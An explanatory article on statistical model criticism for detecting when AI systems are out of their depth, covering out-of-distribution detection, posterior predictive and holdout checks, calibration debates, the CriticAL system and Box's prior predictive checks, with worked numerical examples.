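# Detecting when an AI system is out of its depth with statistical model criticism

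## What does it mean for an AI system to be out of its depth?

Model criticism is the part of statistics that tests whether a model is consistent with data, rather than assuming it is and drawing conclusions from it. Statisticians developed it for small models, such as a regression or a model of repeated measurements. A posterior predictive check, one of its standard tools, compares real data with data simulated from the fitted model. A test for prior-data conflict looks for observations that would be very surprising under the model's prior assumptions. A check of calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted probability of an event with how often the event happened. Any of these could in principle reveal that a large neural network is in a situation its makers did not prepare it for. Few researchers have tried them on such networks, so much of the case for using them there is extrapolated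 from smaller models.

An AI system is out of its depth in situations where neither its training nor its assumptions give any reason to trust its answer. The answer can still be right. For example, a forecasting model trained only on European data may correctly predict tomorrow's weather in Lima, but its user had no reason to rely on that forecast. The forecast for Lima also has the same format as one for Lyon, and perhaps the same stated confidence.

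AI safety researchers have wanted a warning for this for about a decade. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote that a system that meets data unlike its training data should often perform well anyway, and should recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident in the wrong transcriptions. Plaut makes a present-day version of the argument in a research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on counters that held only mugs and ingredients, and now finds a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data doesn't settle which. Since no training set covers every such case, Plaut wants the robot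 to detect when it is in one, and then ask for help or do something safe until help arrives.

### Four situations that people confuse

The clearest case is an unfamiliar input, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane, so neither of its possible answers is correct. In other cases the input is unfamiliar but a correct answer exists, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives a cartoon of a cat.

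An AI system can still be right about unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test pictures for a network that classifies small photographs into ten everyday categories. Its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at a brightness factor of two, 55% at three and 38% at four. It is hard to say at which factor the pictures became unfamiliar, and a detector that rejected every picture at factor two would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

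A model can also be out of its depth on familiar inputs, which is harder to detect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure analysis of AI risk, notes that the distribution of inputs can stay the same while the relationship between inputs and targets changes. Suppose a model predicts from application forms whether borrowers will repay, and then a recession arrives. The same sort of people send in the same sort of forms, but fewer of them repay. The change shows up only in the repayments, which come in months later. Many methods for coping with new data assume this doesn't happen, because they treat the probability of each answer given the input as fixed. Amodei and colleagues called that assumption untestable and warned that it could lead to silent failures.

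Then there are tasks beyond the model's ability. The question is ordinary, the world has not changed, and the model gets it wrong all the same. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which its answer matches the true one:

scope of *f* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = correct answer for *x* }

Retraining a network or changing its architecture changes its scope, even if the training data stays the same. Part of the training data usually lies outside the scope, since classifiers rarely get all of it right. A detector of unfamiliar inputs will miss those errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds for such detectors, therefore judges a detector by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input was familiar.

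Finally, some outcomes are uncertain because they are random. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% probability of heads will guess wrong half the time, but it is not out of its depth, because no model could do better.

The practical reason to distinguish these cases is that their remedies differ. More varied training data help with unfamiliar inputs, and data on recent outcomes help with a changed relation. A task beyond the model's ability calls for a better model or for handing the job to a person. There is no remedy for the coin. Aviation engineers already build some of these distinctions into their designs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One kind checks that the aircraft is within the operating conditions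 the designers specified, another detects images unlike the training data, and the third detects signs that the network is about to fail. A changed relation is rare in this task, because what counts as a runway stays the same, but it is common in lending and medicine.

### Priors, posteriors and predictions

Most of the vocabulary of model criticism comes from Bayesian statistics, and one small example is enough to introduce it. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of fair coins, which land heads half the time, and bent coins, which land heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it three times, and gets three heads.

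The *prior* is the probability of each possibility before any toss, here one half each for fair and bent. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed tosses under each possibility, which is 0.5³ = 0.125 for a fair coin and 0.8³ = 0.512 for a bent one. The *posterior* is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the results for the two possibilities add up to one. For the bent coin it is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 0.80.

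The *predictive distribution* is the probabilities the model gives to data not yet observed. It averages the predictions under each possibility, weighted by that possibility's probability. Before any toss, the *prior predictive* probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. After the three heads, the *posterior predictive* probability is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.74.

Now suppose that the coin came from somewhere else and actually lands heads only 20% of the time. No setting of the model describes this coin, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*. If 100 tosses give 20 heads, the same arithmetic yields odds of more than 10²⁷ to one that the coin is fair, and a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. The odds are so high because the fair coin fits the data badly but the other candidate fits far worse, and the calculation compares them only with each other.

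A *foundation model* is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then put to many uses. Most of the large language models behind chatbots are foundation models. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes them, too, as predictive distributions, because they assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. When the input includes a few worked examples of a task, the predictions shift to suit the task without any change to the network's weights, which is called *in-context learning*. By analogy with the coins, the predictions before the examples correspond to a prior predictive distribution and those after them to a posterior predictive one. But nobody wrote down a prior for a language model. Whatever serves as one is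 implicit in billions of weights, so it is much harder to say what would count as misspecification.

Even a network big enough to represent anything may not escape this problem. Amodei and colleagues argue that if the model family contained every possible computer program, a finite amount of data would still only be enough to learn programs up to a certain length, and the process that generates the data might need a longer one.

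*Aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from chance in the outcome. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more knowledge would presumably reduce it. In the coin example, not knowing which kind of coin came out of the box is epistemic, and not knowing how the next toss will land is aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues stress that the distinction only makes sense within a given model. Someone who knew the exact physical state of a coin in flight could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that had looked aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic.

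### Why a model's own uncertainty can mislead

A model therefore computes both kinds of uncertainty under its own assumptions, and neither accounts for the possibility that those assumptions are wrong. For example, suppose a model assumes that each thermometer reading equals the true temperature plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The actual thermometer also reads 1 degree too high, but the model has no term for that error.

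Someone takes 100 temperature readings in a room that is at 20 degrees, and the readings average about 21. The standard error of the average is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 × 0.1, or roughly 20.8 to 21.2. The true temperature is about ten standard errors from the centre of this interval. Taking 10,000 readings makes the result worse, because the interval shrinks to about 20.98 to 21.02 but is still centred near 21.

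The interval contains the truth less often as readings accumulate. With a single reading, it is wide enough to contain the truth about 83% of the time despite the bias. With four readings it does so 48% of the time, and with 100 practically never. The epistemic uncertainty shrinks as it should under the model, but the error stays at 1 degree.

Some errors can't be detected from the data alone, which limits model criticism as much as any other method. If a biased thermometer's readings scatter around 21 degrees just as readings of a true 21 would, no test of those readings alone can find the bias. Finding it requires outside information, such as a reading from a second thermometer or firm prior knowledge of how warm the room can be.

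Neural networks fail in similar ways. A classifier's probabilities express uncertainty about which label to assign, which Li and colleagues distinguish from uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data. An ambiguous picture of a cat can produce high uncertainty even though it is familiar, while a picture of an airplane can be confidently labelled "dog" if it shares the features the network uses to tell dogs from cats. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found the same weakness in networks that read medical images. Methods that relied on the network's confidence missed unfamiliar artefacts, partly because such artefacts do not consistently make a network less confident.

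Detectors have had even more trouble with agents that act than with classifiers. In the video game CoinRun, an agent must reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Trained agents collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. Plaut's group let the agent hand control to a more capable player whenever a detector fired. Several established detectors, including one that used the disagreement among an ensemble of networks, did no better than asking for help at random. The best rule asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, which amounted to giving up after a while. Moving a small yellow coin is a subtle change, and Plaut suspects that it differs in kind from the changes that people usually design detectors for.

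Current language models, too, often answer when they should decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, consists of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" takes all the questions that a model did not get right and gives the share on which it offered a wrong answer, as opposed to declining or answering in part:

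hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

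A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero, so the rate should be read alongside accuracy. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and Carbon 58%, so neither got its low rate by refusing everything. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline the questions it can't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was only 46. That implies it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right.

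The benchmark mostly measures tasks beyond a model's ability, because its questions are in ordinary form and their answers don't change over time. It also measures behaviour, because a model may give an answer even when it assigns that answer a low probability. In that case, the low probability was a usable warning that was not used.

### How to score a detector

A detector gives each situation a numerical score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In classical statistics the score is often a *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model were true. For the odd coin, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives 20 heads or fewer in 100 tosses, which is less than one in a billion. This shows that the fair-coin model fits badly, which the posterior odds of 10²⁷ to one did not show. A p-value is not the probability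 that the model is true, and a large p-value means only that this test found nothing wrong.

At a given alarm threshold, a detector has a *false-alarm rate*, the share of acceptable situations it wrongly flags, and a *detection rate*, the share of bad situations it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes the detector in one number. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad situation gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and coin-flipping gets 0.5. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for them lay from those for the training pictures. The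 AUROC was 0.537. The training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm if bad situations are rare. Suppose 100 situations in 10,000 are bad, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about one alarm in seven is real, so the people who receive them will probably start ignoring them.

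How well a detector scores also depends on whether the evaluator tests it on spotting unfamiliar inputs or on spotting errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 27 collections of unfamiliar images, with two network designs, and found that success at spotting unfamiliar images did not reliably carry over to spotting errors. Very good scores on unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and comparing detectors by those scores did not identify the one that caught errors best. In the medical study, methods based on internal features were better at recognising unfamiliar images, but methods based on confidence were better at predicting failures.

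That leaves the choice of threshold. Examples of future failures are usually not to hand, but examples of acceptable situations are, so a common recipe uses only those. Collect *n* situations that are known to be acceptable and compute the detector's score on each, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. For a new situation, count how many of the *n* scores are at least as high as the new one, and compute

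p = (1 + count) / (*n* + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most 0.05. With 99 reference scores, it does so when no more than four of them equal or exceed the new score. If the new situation is acceptable too, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it will be among the top five at most 5% of the time. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores, and whether or not the model is any good. However, the procedure doesn't guarantee any detection rate, which may be 90% or zero.

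The recipe requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the reference scores and the new score must be equally probable. This condition is easy to break. Reference data from one hospital are not exchangeable with data from acceptable patients at another, where the false-alarm rate may be several times the intended 5%. Successive frames of a video resemble one another, so a hundred of them may carry no more information than two or three independent scenes. A subtler mistake is to take the reference scores from the model's training data. A network usually fits those data better than new data of the same kind, so new situations get more suspicious scores even when nothing is wrong with them.

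## How does a posterior predictive check test a model?

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst uses the fitted model to simulate many datasets, computes some number from each, and sees where the same number for the real data falls among them. If the real data look unlike anything the model generates, the model is wrong in some respect. Unlike the rank-based alarm described above, this check doesn't need a set of situations already known to be acceptable, because its reference scores come from the fitted model.

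Irwin Guttman proposed a check of this kind in 1967. In 1980 George Box compared data with the prior predictive distribution, and in 1984 Donald Rubin kept Box's framework but used the posterior predictive distribution instead. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, consider Rubin's version more practical for diagnosing models. Rubin reasoned, as quoted in Blei's lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks* (2011), that if a model is appropriate, repeating the study under it should give data that resemble the actual data in the ways that matter. The analyst has to decide which ways matter and what counts as a repetition. For example, a study of several drugs could be repeated with the same drugs or with new ones from the same population, and Rubin pointed out that the analyst may be interested only in the drugs already studied.

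Xiao-Li Meng analysed the resulting p-values in 1994. In 1996, Gelman, Meng and Stern gave the method its standard form, in which the number computed from each dataset can also depend on the model's unknown parameters.

### The procedure

A check takes five steps:

1. Fit the model to the real data *y*. This gives a posterior distribution for the model's parameters, written *θ*.
2. Choose a discrepancy *D*, such as the average, the largest value or the mean squared error.
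3. Draw a value of *θ* from the posterior and use it to simulate a replicated dataset *y*′ of the same size as the real one.
4. Compute *D* for the replicated data and for the real data, using the same *θ*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count how often the replicated data have a discrepancy at least as large as the real data.

The share of repetitions in which this happens estimates the posterior predictive p-value:

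p = Pr( *D*(*y*′, *θ*) ≥ *D*(*y*, *θ*) given *y* )

A posterior predictive p-value near 0 means the discrepancy for the real data is larger than almost all of those the model generates, and a value near 1 means it is smaller than almost all of them. Either is a sign of misfit.

Suppose a workshop logs its machine faults for ten days, with one fault on each of nine days and 11 on the other. An analyst models the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. With a prior proportional to 1/rate, the posterior for the daily rate is Gamma(20, 10), where 20 is the total number of faults and 10 is the number of days. Its mean is 20/10 = 2 and its standard deviation is √20/10, or about 0.45.

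The constant-rate model is a poor fit for a workshop with nine quiet days and one terrible one, but the reported estimate of 2 faults a day, plus or minus 0.45, doesn't show this. A hundred days with the same mix of counts would shrink the standard deviation to 0.14, so the estimate would look more precise even though the model fit no better.

If the discrepancy is the average number of faults per day, the model passes, because ten simulated days have an average of at least 2 with a probability of exactly 0.5. If it is the largest daily count, the model fails badly, because only about one in 2,700 simulated ten-day logs includes a day with 11 or more faults. If it is the number of days without any fault, the model passes again, because the real log has no such days and neither do about a quarter of simulated logs.

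A check can detect a fault in the model only if the fault changes the discrepancy. The average could not reveal a fault here because fitting the model had already matched its rate to the average.

With real data too, a model can fail a check with one discrepancy and pass with another. In 1882 Simon Newcomb timed light over 7,442 metres. On the scale he used, 64 of his 66 measurements lie between 16 and 40, and the other two are −2 and −44. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) describes how a textbook by Gelman and co-authors checked a normal distribution against these data. The normal distribution clearly failed when the discrepancy was the smallest measurement. When the discrepancy was a measure of asymmetry in the middle of the data, it passed with a p-value of 0.26, estimated from 200 simulations. Hjort and his co-authors ran a million simulations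 and got 0.208.

A model can also pass because its predictions are vague. In *The Posterior Predictive Null*, Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022) fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters to points generated in three clusters. All four models passed, including the two with too few clusters, which could widen their clusters to cover the data. To choose among the models, they tested whether data simulated from a simpler model would pass the check for a more complex one. Data from the three-cluster model passed the check for the four-cluster model, so the fourth cluster added nothing. Data from the one- and two-cluster models failed the check for the three-cluster model.

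### Why the p-values crowd around one half

It was no coincidence that the average gave a p-value of one half. Take a normal model with known standard deviation *σ*, an unknown mean and a nearly flat prior, fitted to *n* observations. The posterior for the mean centres on the observed average, and so do the averages of replicated datasets:

average of *y*′ ~ Normal( average of *y*, 2*σ*²/*n* )

Half of that variance comes from uncertainty about the mean and half from chance in the new data. The reference distribution is centred on the observed average, so the p-value is one half whatever the data. Moran and colleagues show that this holds even when the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces such extreme values that it has no mean.

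Statisticians call this the double use of data. The analyst tests the model on the same data used to fit it, and the fit has already pulled the model's predictions toward those observations. The problem affects even a test based on the largest count in the fault log. The model gives any single day a 1 in 27,000 chance of 11 or more faults when fitted to all ten days, but a 1 in 2.8 million chance when fitted to only the nine quiet days. Including the bad day in the fit therefore makes a count that high about a hundred times more probable under the model.

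A "sampled" p-value is the ordinary p-value of the data under a single *θ* drawn from the posterior. If the model and its prior are right, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, at least when the discrepancy varies continuously. *Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees* (2023) notes that the posterior predictive p-value is the average of the sampled p-values over the posterior. Averages vary less than the values averaged, so posterior predictive p-values bunch in the middle. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) proves a precise version of this, which implies that a 5% threshold gives false alarms at most 10% of the time when the model and prior are right. In practice the rate is often far below 5%.

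Posterior predictive checks raise few false alarms, but they often miss bad models too. In *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, Li and Huggins (2022) ran a larger experiment similar to the workshop example. They fitted a Poisson model to counts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 402, whereas a Poisson distribution with that mean has a variance of 2. With the average as the discrepancy, the ordinary posterior predictive check almost never detected the mismatch, even with thousands of observations.

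### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. Moran, Blei and Ranganath call this a holdout predictive check, and Li and Huggins independently developed the same method. Both groups proved that, under standard conditions and with enough data, its p-values are *calibrated*, meaning that when the model is right, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A 5% threshold then wrongly flags a correct model 5% of the time.

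In the workshop example, suppose the analyst fits the model to five days and tests it on the other five, again using the average. If the bad day is among the test days, the estimated rate is near 1, and the chance of a test average as high as the observed one is about 0.01. If the bad day is among the days used for fitting, the estimated rate is near 3, and the chance of a test average as low as the observed one is about 0.02. The average exposes the problem in both cases, although it was useless as a discrepancy on the full data.

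Moran's group found similar gains in larger models. In one experiment, they fitted a linear model to data with a nonlinear structure. The ordinary check rejected the model in 12.6% of trials and the holdout check in 63.2%. In another, they fitted topic models to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of themes. The holdout check began to reject models with more than about 200 topics, which had started to memorise the articles. The ordinary check rejected none, even at 1,000 topics.

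Holding out data leaves less for fitting the model and less for finding its faults. The p-value depends on which observations land in which part, and the test cannot use discrepancies that need all the observations together. When the data have structure, the method of splitting also matters. For a model meant to forecast far ahead, for example, Li and Huggins suggest holding out the end of the series rather than stretches throughout it.

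Their theory also shows that a holdout check can miss a fault even with unlimited data. Suppose a normal model assumes the wrong standard deviation, and the discrepancy is the average. The model can still match the average, so the detection rate levels off as the data grow. By their formula, the rate for a 5% test levels off at about a third if the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, and near zero if it is half the assumed one.

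To get around this, Li and Huggins divide the data into many groups, run a holdout check on each, and test whether the resulting p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given enough data, this test detects any consistent unevenness. On the Poisson data with the huge variance, a single holdout check levelled off at a detection rate of around 90%, while the divided check reached 100%. The divided check takes about as much computing as one ordinary fit, but it only suits large datasets. Li and Huggins recommend slightly fewer than √*N* groups for *N* observations, so 5,000 observations make about 65 groups of 77. At that size, some poorly chosen splits within the groups still gave too many false alarms.

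Leaving out one observation at a time wastes much less data. For each observation *y*ᵢ, the analyst computes the probability, under a model fitted to all the others, of a value no larger than *y*ᵢ:

*u*ᵢ = Pr( *y*′ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ given all observations except *y*ᵢ )

This is the leave-one-out probability integral transform. For continuous data and a good model, the values *u*ᵢ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up at both ends, for example, the predictions are too narrow. The analyst does not need to refit the model for every observation, because reweighting the draws from a single fit usually gives a good approximation.

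However, each observation helps to fit the model used for all the others, so the values are not independent. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that this dependence matters in finite samples and that its size depends on the complexity of the model. Standard tests for an even spread assume independence, so they reject too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that allow for the dependence, which detected faults much more often in their experiments. But the method checks observations one at a time, so it may miss a fault that lies only in how observations relate to one another.

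*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) avoids splitting the data. If the parameters come from the prior and the data come from the model, then posterior draws, averaged over datasets, have the same distribution as prior draws. The method rewrites every random quantity in the model as a number between 0 and 1 and tests whether posterior draws of these numbers are evenly spread and independent. This takes one fit and gives default tests for any model. But a fault in one part of the model can make another part look wrong. If the noise has far more extreme values than the model assumes, the estimated noise level may look suspicious too, even though its prior was reasonable.

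### Does calibration help to find faults?

Hjort and colleagues kept the ordinary check and rescaled its result. They simulate many datasets from the prior and the model, compute the posterior predictive p-value of each, and see where the real one ranks among them:

calibrated p = Pr( p(*Y*) ≤ p(*y*) ), with *Y* simulated from the prior and the model

This p-value is calibrated by construction, but computing it requires a simulation inside a simulation. A thousand simulated datasets may need a thousand further fits, each with its own replicated datasets. *Computational methods for fast Bayesian model assessment via calibrated posterior p-values* (2023) explores ways to speed this up. The method also needs a prior that can be simulated from. The 1/rate prior in the workshop example would not work because its total probability is infinite.

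The argument for rescaling is that raw p-values are hard to interpret. In one of Hjort's examples, ten observations from a normal distribution with a moderately informative prior, the raw p-value can never exceed about 0.515 and mostly lies above 0.25. A value of 0.2 would therefore be unusually low, though most readers would find it unremarkable. Hjort and colleagues object to the conclusion drawn from Newcomb's data for the same reason. They argue that nobody can tell whether a p-value of 0.208 is surprising without knowing which values to expect from a correct model. They say that calibration can reveal conflicts that are not apparent from the raw p-values.

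Moran and colleagues disagree that calibration solves the problem. They point out that any random number can be rescaled to spread evenly between 0 and 1, but rescaling adds no information about misfit to a number that had none. In their example of a normal model with the average as the discrepancy, the raw p-value is one half for both normal and Cauchy data, and the rescaled p-value is spread evenly for both. The holdout p-value is spread evenly for normal data but falls at the extremes for Cauchy data. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, two ways of rescaling also failed to reveal severe overfitting that the holdout check detected.

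Both sides seem partly right. If faulty models tend to get a raw p-value of 0.2 and correct ones 0.4, a 5% threshold flags none of the faulty models, and rescaling the p-values can fix that. But Hjort's rescaling applies the same increasing function to every p-value for a given model and prior, so it preserves their order and cannot improve the AUROC, which depends only on order. If the discrepancy hardly responds to the fault, detecting the fault requires a different discrepancy or held-out data.

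Some Bayesians doubt that calibration matters. Bayarri and Castellanos, who proposed calibrated checks for models of grouped data in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008), concede that someone who trusts a carefully chosen prior could reasonably do without calibration. In *Rejoinder* (2008), they reply to critics that casual users will read any p-value as if it were calibrated. Blei, in his lecture notes, advises looking at graphs and not using these checks for hard decisions such as rocket launches. That is sensible for a statistician revising a model, but an automatic alarm has to go off or stay silent with no one looking at a graph, so its designer needs to know the false-alarm rate.

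### Checking deep generative models

Many neural networks that generate data use *latent variables*, a small set of hidden numbers that represent each data point. A variational autoencoder, for example, learns to compress each picture into a few such numbers and decode them back into a picture. To produce a new picture, it draws the latent variables from a simple prior, usually a normal distribution, and decodes them. The results often look unrealistic because the latent values of real pictures don't follow that prior.

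Developers increasingly train a model with the simple prior but generate by drawing from the *aggregated posterior*, the distribution of latent values that the trained model assigns to real data. A wrong prior then no longer implies bad output, so checking the prior would not show whether the output is bad.

*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) extends the holdout check to this case. The method uses one part of the data to train the model, a second to provide the latent values to draw from, and a third as held-out data. It generates replicated datasets from those latent values and compares them with the held-out data using a chosen discrepancy.

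They first tried this on probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical model that explains many measurements by a few latent factors. Each simulated data point had ten measurements that depended on two factors. They used 5,000 points for training and 5,000 for the latent values, and held out 1,000. The discrepancy was the average of all measurements. They repeated the experiment on 500 datasets. When the true factors followed the normal prior, the p-values were spread almost evenly, whether the replicated data came from the prior or from the aggregated posterior.

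They then drew the factors from two clusters, one with 70% of the points around (3, 3) and the other around (−1, −1), while the fitted model kept its normal prior centred on zero. The true factors now averaged 1.8 each rather than 0. The model almost always failed the check when data were generated from the prior, but the p-values were still close to evenly spread when data were generated from the aggregated posterior. The model passed this second check despite its wrong prior because the generating procedure no longer relied on that prior. As in the workshop, though, a check on the average gives little information about other features of the data.

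Dutta and Moran prove that the check is calibrated when the latent factors can be recovered well from the data and the held-out set is small relative to the other two. A very large held-out set would expose the small estimation errors that every fitted model has.

The results for variational autoencoders were more mixed. On simulated data with many extreme values, the p-values clustered near 0 and 1. On daily returns of two stock indices and on pictures of handwritten digits, they were consistent with an even spread when the latent values came directly from real data. For the digits, the discrepancy measured how strongly each picture resembled the average picture of some digit. Dutta and Moran suggest that imperfect training or approximation may explain the uneven p-values. If so, a failed check on a deep model may result from how the model was fitted rather than from an unsuitable model,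 and the p-value alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Using a language model to choose the discrepancy

Apart from the leave-one-out check and Covington and Miller's method, all these checks leave the analyst to think of the right discrepancy, which takes knowledge of both the model and the subject. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, gave this job to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. Here the language model is the critic, and the thing it criticises is an ordinary statistical model. (Testing a language model's own predictions requires other tools, such as the generative predictive p-value.)

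CriticAL gives the language model a description of the dataset and the code of the statistical model, but not the data. The language model writes discrepancies as short Python functions, typically 24 of them. The system runs each function on the real data and on simulated datasets to get a p-value. Because 24 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 71% of the time, the system applies a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The language model can propose a bad discrepancy, but the corrected p-values determine which discrepancies count as evidence. The language model then explains the significant results in plain words.

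With the (1 + count)/(*n* + 1) formula given earlier, a check of 24 discrepancies at a 5% threshold needs at least 479 simulated datasets for any result to be significant after the correction.

To measure detection and false-alarm rates, the researchers paired datasets with models that were either correct or lacked something important. In one faulty pairing, they fitted a normal distribution to data with more extreme values than a normal distribution allows. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, and at every false-alarm rate CriticAL detected more faults than a standard check on the mean and variance. For the data with extreme values, it proposed kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, as a statistician might have.

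Another test used simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses. The initial model left out the floor on which each measurement was taken, and the dataset included two irrelevant columns as decoys. CriticAL proposed 20 criticisms, of which five were statistically significant, and four of those five correctly identified the floor as the problem. A language model that criticised the predictions directly, without significance tests, gave generic advice, and the revisions based on it often added every available column.

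The researchers then ran CriticAL on 36 pairs of real datasets and models written by experts. Two other language models compared its criticisms with those of the direct approach. They rated CriticAL's as more transparent in about 97% of comparisons, better tailored to the model in 98%, and more useful for revision in 76%. Three doctoral students in statistics, who didn't know which method had produced which criticism, mostly agreed with these ratings on a sample of ten pairs.

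CriticAL's criticisms also helped a language model improve the original models. The revised version predicted better by more than two standard errors on 82% of the datasets and worse by that margin on 6%. These figures are for the best of several revisions, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. A fairer comparison is with a critic that received only the original model's code. Revisions based on CriticAL's criticisms predicted better than revisions based on that critic's by more than two standard errors on 53% of the datasets and worse on 29%, so a good part of the improvement may come from what a language model can guess by reading the code.

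Some of CriticAL's failures occurred because it could not see the data. For a dataset on mesquite bushes, the statistical model could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative. CriticAL did not suggest the change of scale that would have fixed this, although the need for it was obvious from the data.

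## Can new data be tested against what a model expected?

Unlike a posterior predictive check, the check that George Box proposed in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) uses the data only once. It compares the data with the prior predictive distribution, which the analyst can work out before collecting anything. Box divides a Bayesian model into two factors:

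p(data, parameters) = p(data) × p(parameters given data)

The second factor is the posterior, which takes the model for granted. Only the first factor, the prior predictive distribution, can discredit the model. If *m* is the density of that distribution, *y* the observed dataset and *Y* a dataset simulated from *m*, Box's p-value is

p = Pr( *m*(*Y*) ≤ *m*(*y*) )

A small value means that the model rarely generates anything as improbable as the data.

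Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, gives an example with ten trials that can each succeed or fail. The prior for the success rate has a mean of 20% and counts for as much as 20 earlier trials, four of them successful. Three successes in the ten new trials would be unremarkable, but eight would have a p-value of 0.0013. Bayes' theorem would still produce a posterior with a mean of 12/30, or 40%, which resembles neither the prior (20%) nor the data (80%). Box observes that nothing in the calculation of the posterior shows this mismatch.

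The failure is worse if the prior is very concentrated. The posterior then stays close to 20% whatever the data, so the analyst learns nothing from the trials. The predictive check still works, and in this extreme case it becomes the ordinary significance test of a 20% success rate.

### A confident posterior in the middle of a conflict

A second example shows how little we can learn from the posterior. Suppose a quantity's prior is Normal(0, 1), and four measurements, each with noise of standard deviation 1, average 3. The standard error of the average is 1/√4 = 0.5. Under the model, the average equals the true quantity plus noise, so its prior predictive distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The observed average is 3/√1.25, or about 2.7, standard deviations from the mean, for a p-value of about 0.007.

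The posterior weights the prior mean and the observed average by their precisions, which are 1/1² = 1 and 1/0.5² = 4:

posterior mean = (1 × 0 + 4 × 3) / (1 + 4) = 2.4

posterior standard deviation = 1/√(1 + 4) ≈ 0.45

The observed average does not appear in the second formula. If the measurements had averaged 0, matching the prior exactly, the posterior would have been 0 plus or minus 0.45. A user who sees only the estimate and its margin therefore can't tell whether the data conflicted with the prior.

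The prior also distorts the estimate more as its conflict with the data grows. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019) make this point in general terms in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*. Here the prior pulls the estimate a fifth of the way from the observed average towards zero, a shift of 0.6 for an average of 3 and 1.2 for an average of 6. The reported margin is the same in both cases.

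### Is the prior wrong, or the likelihood?

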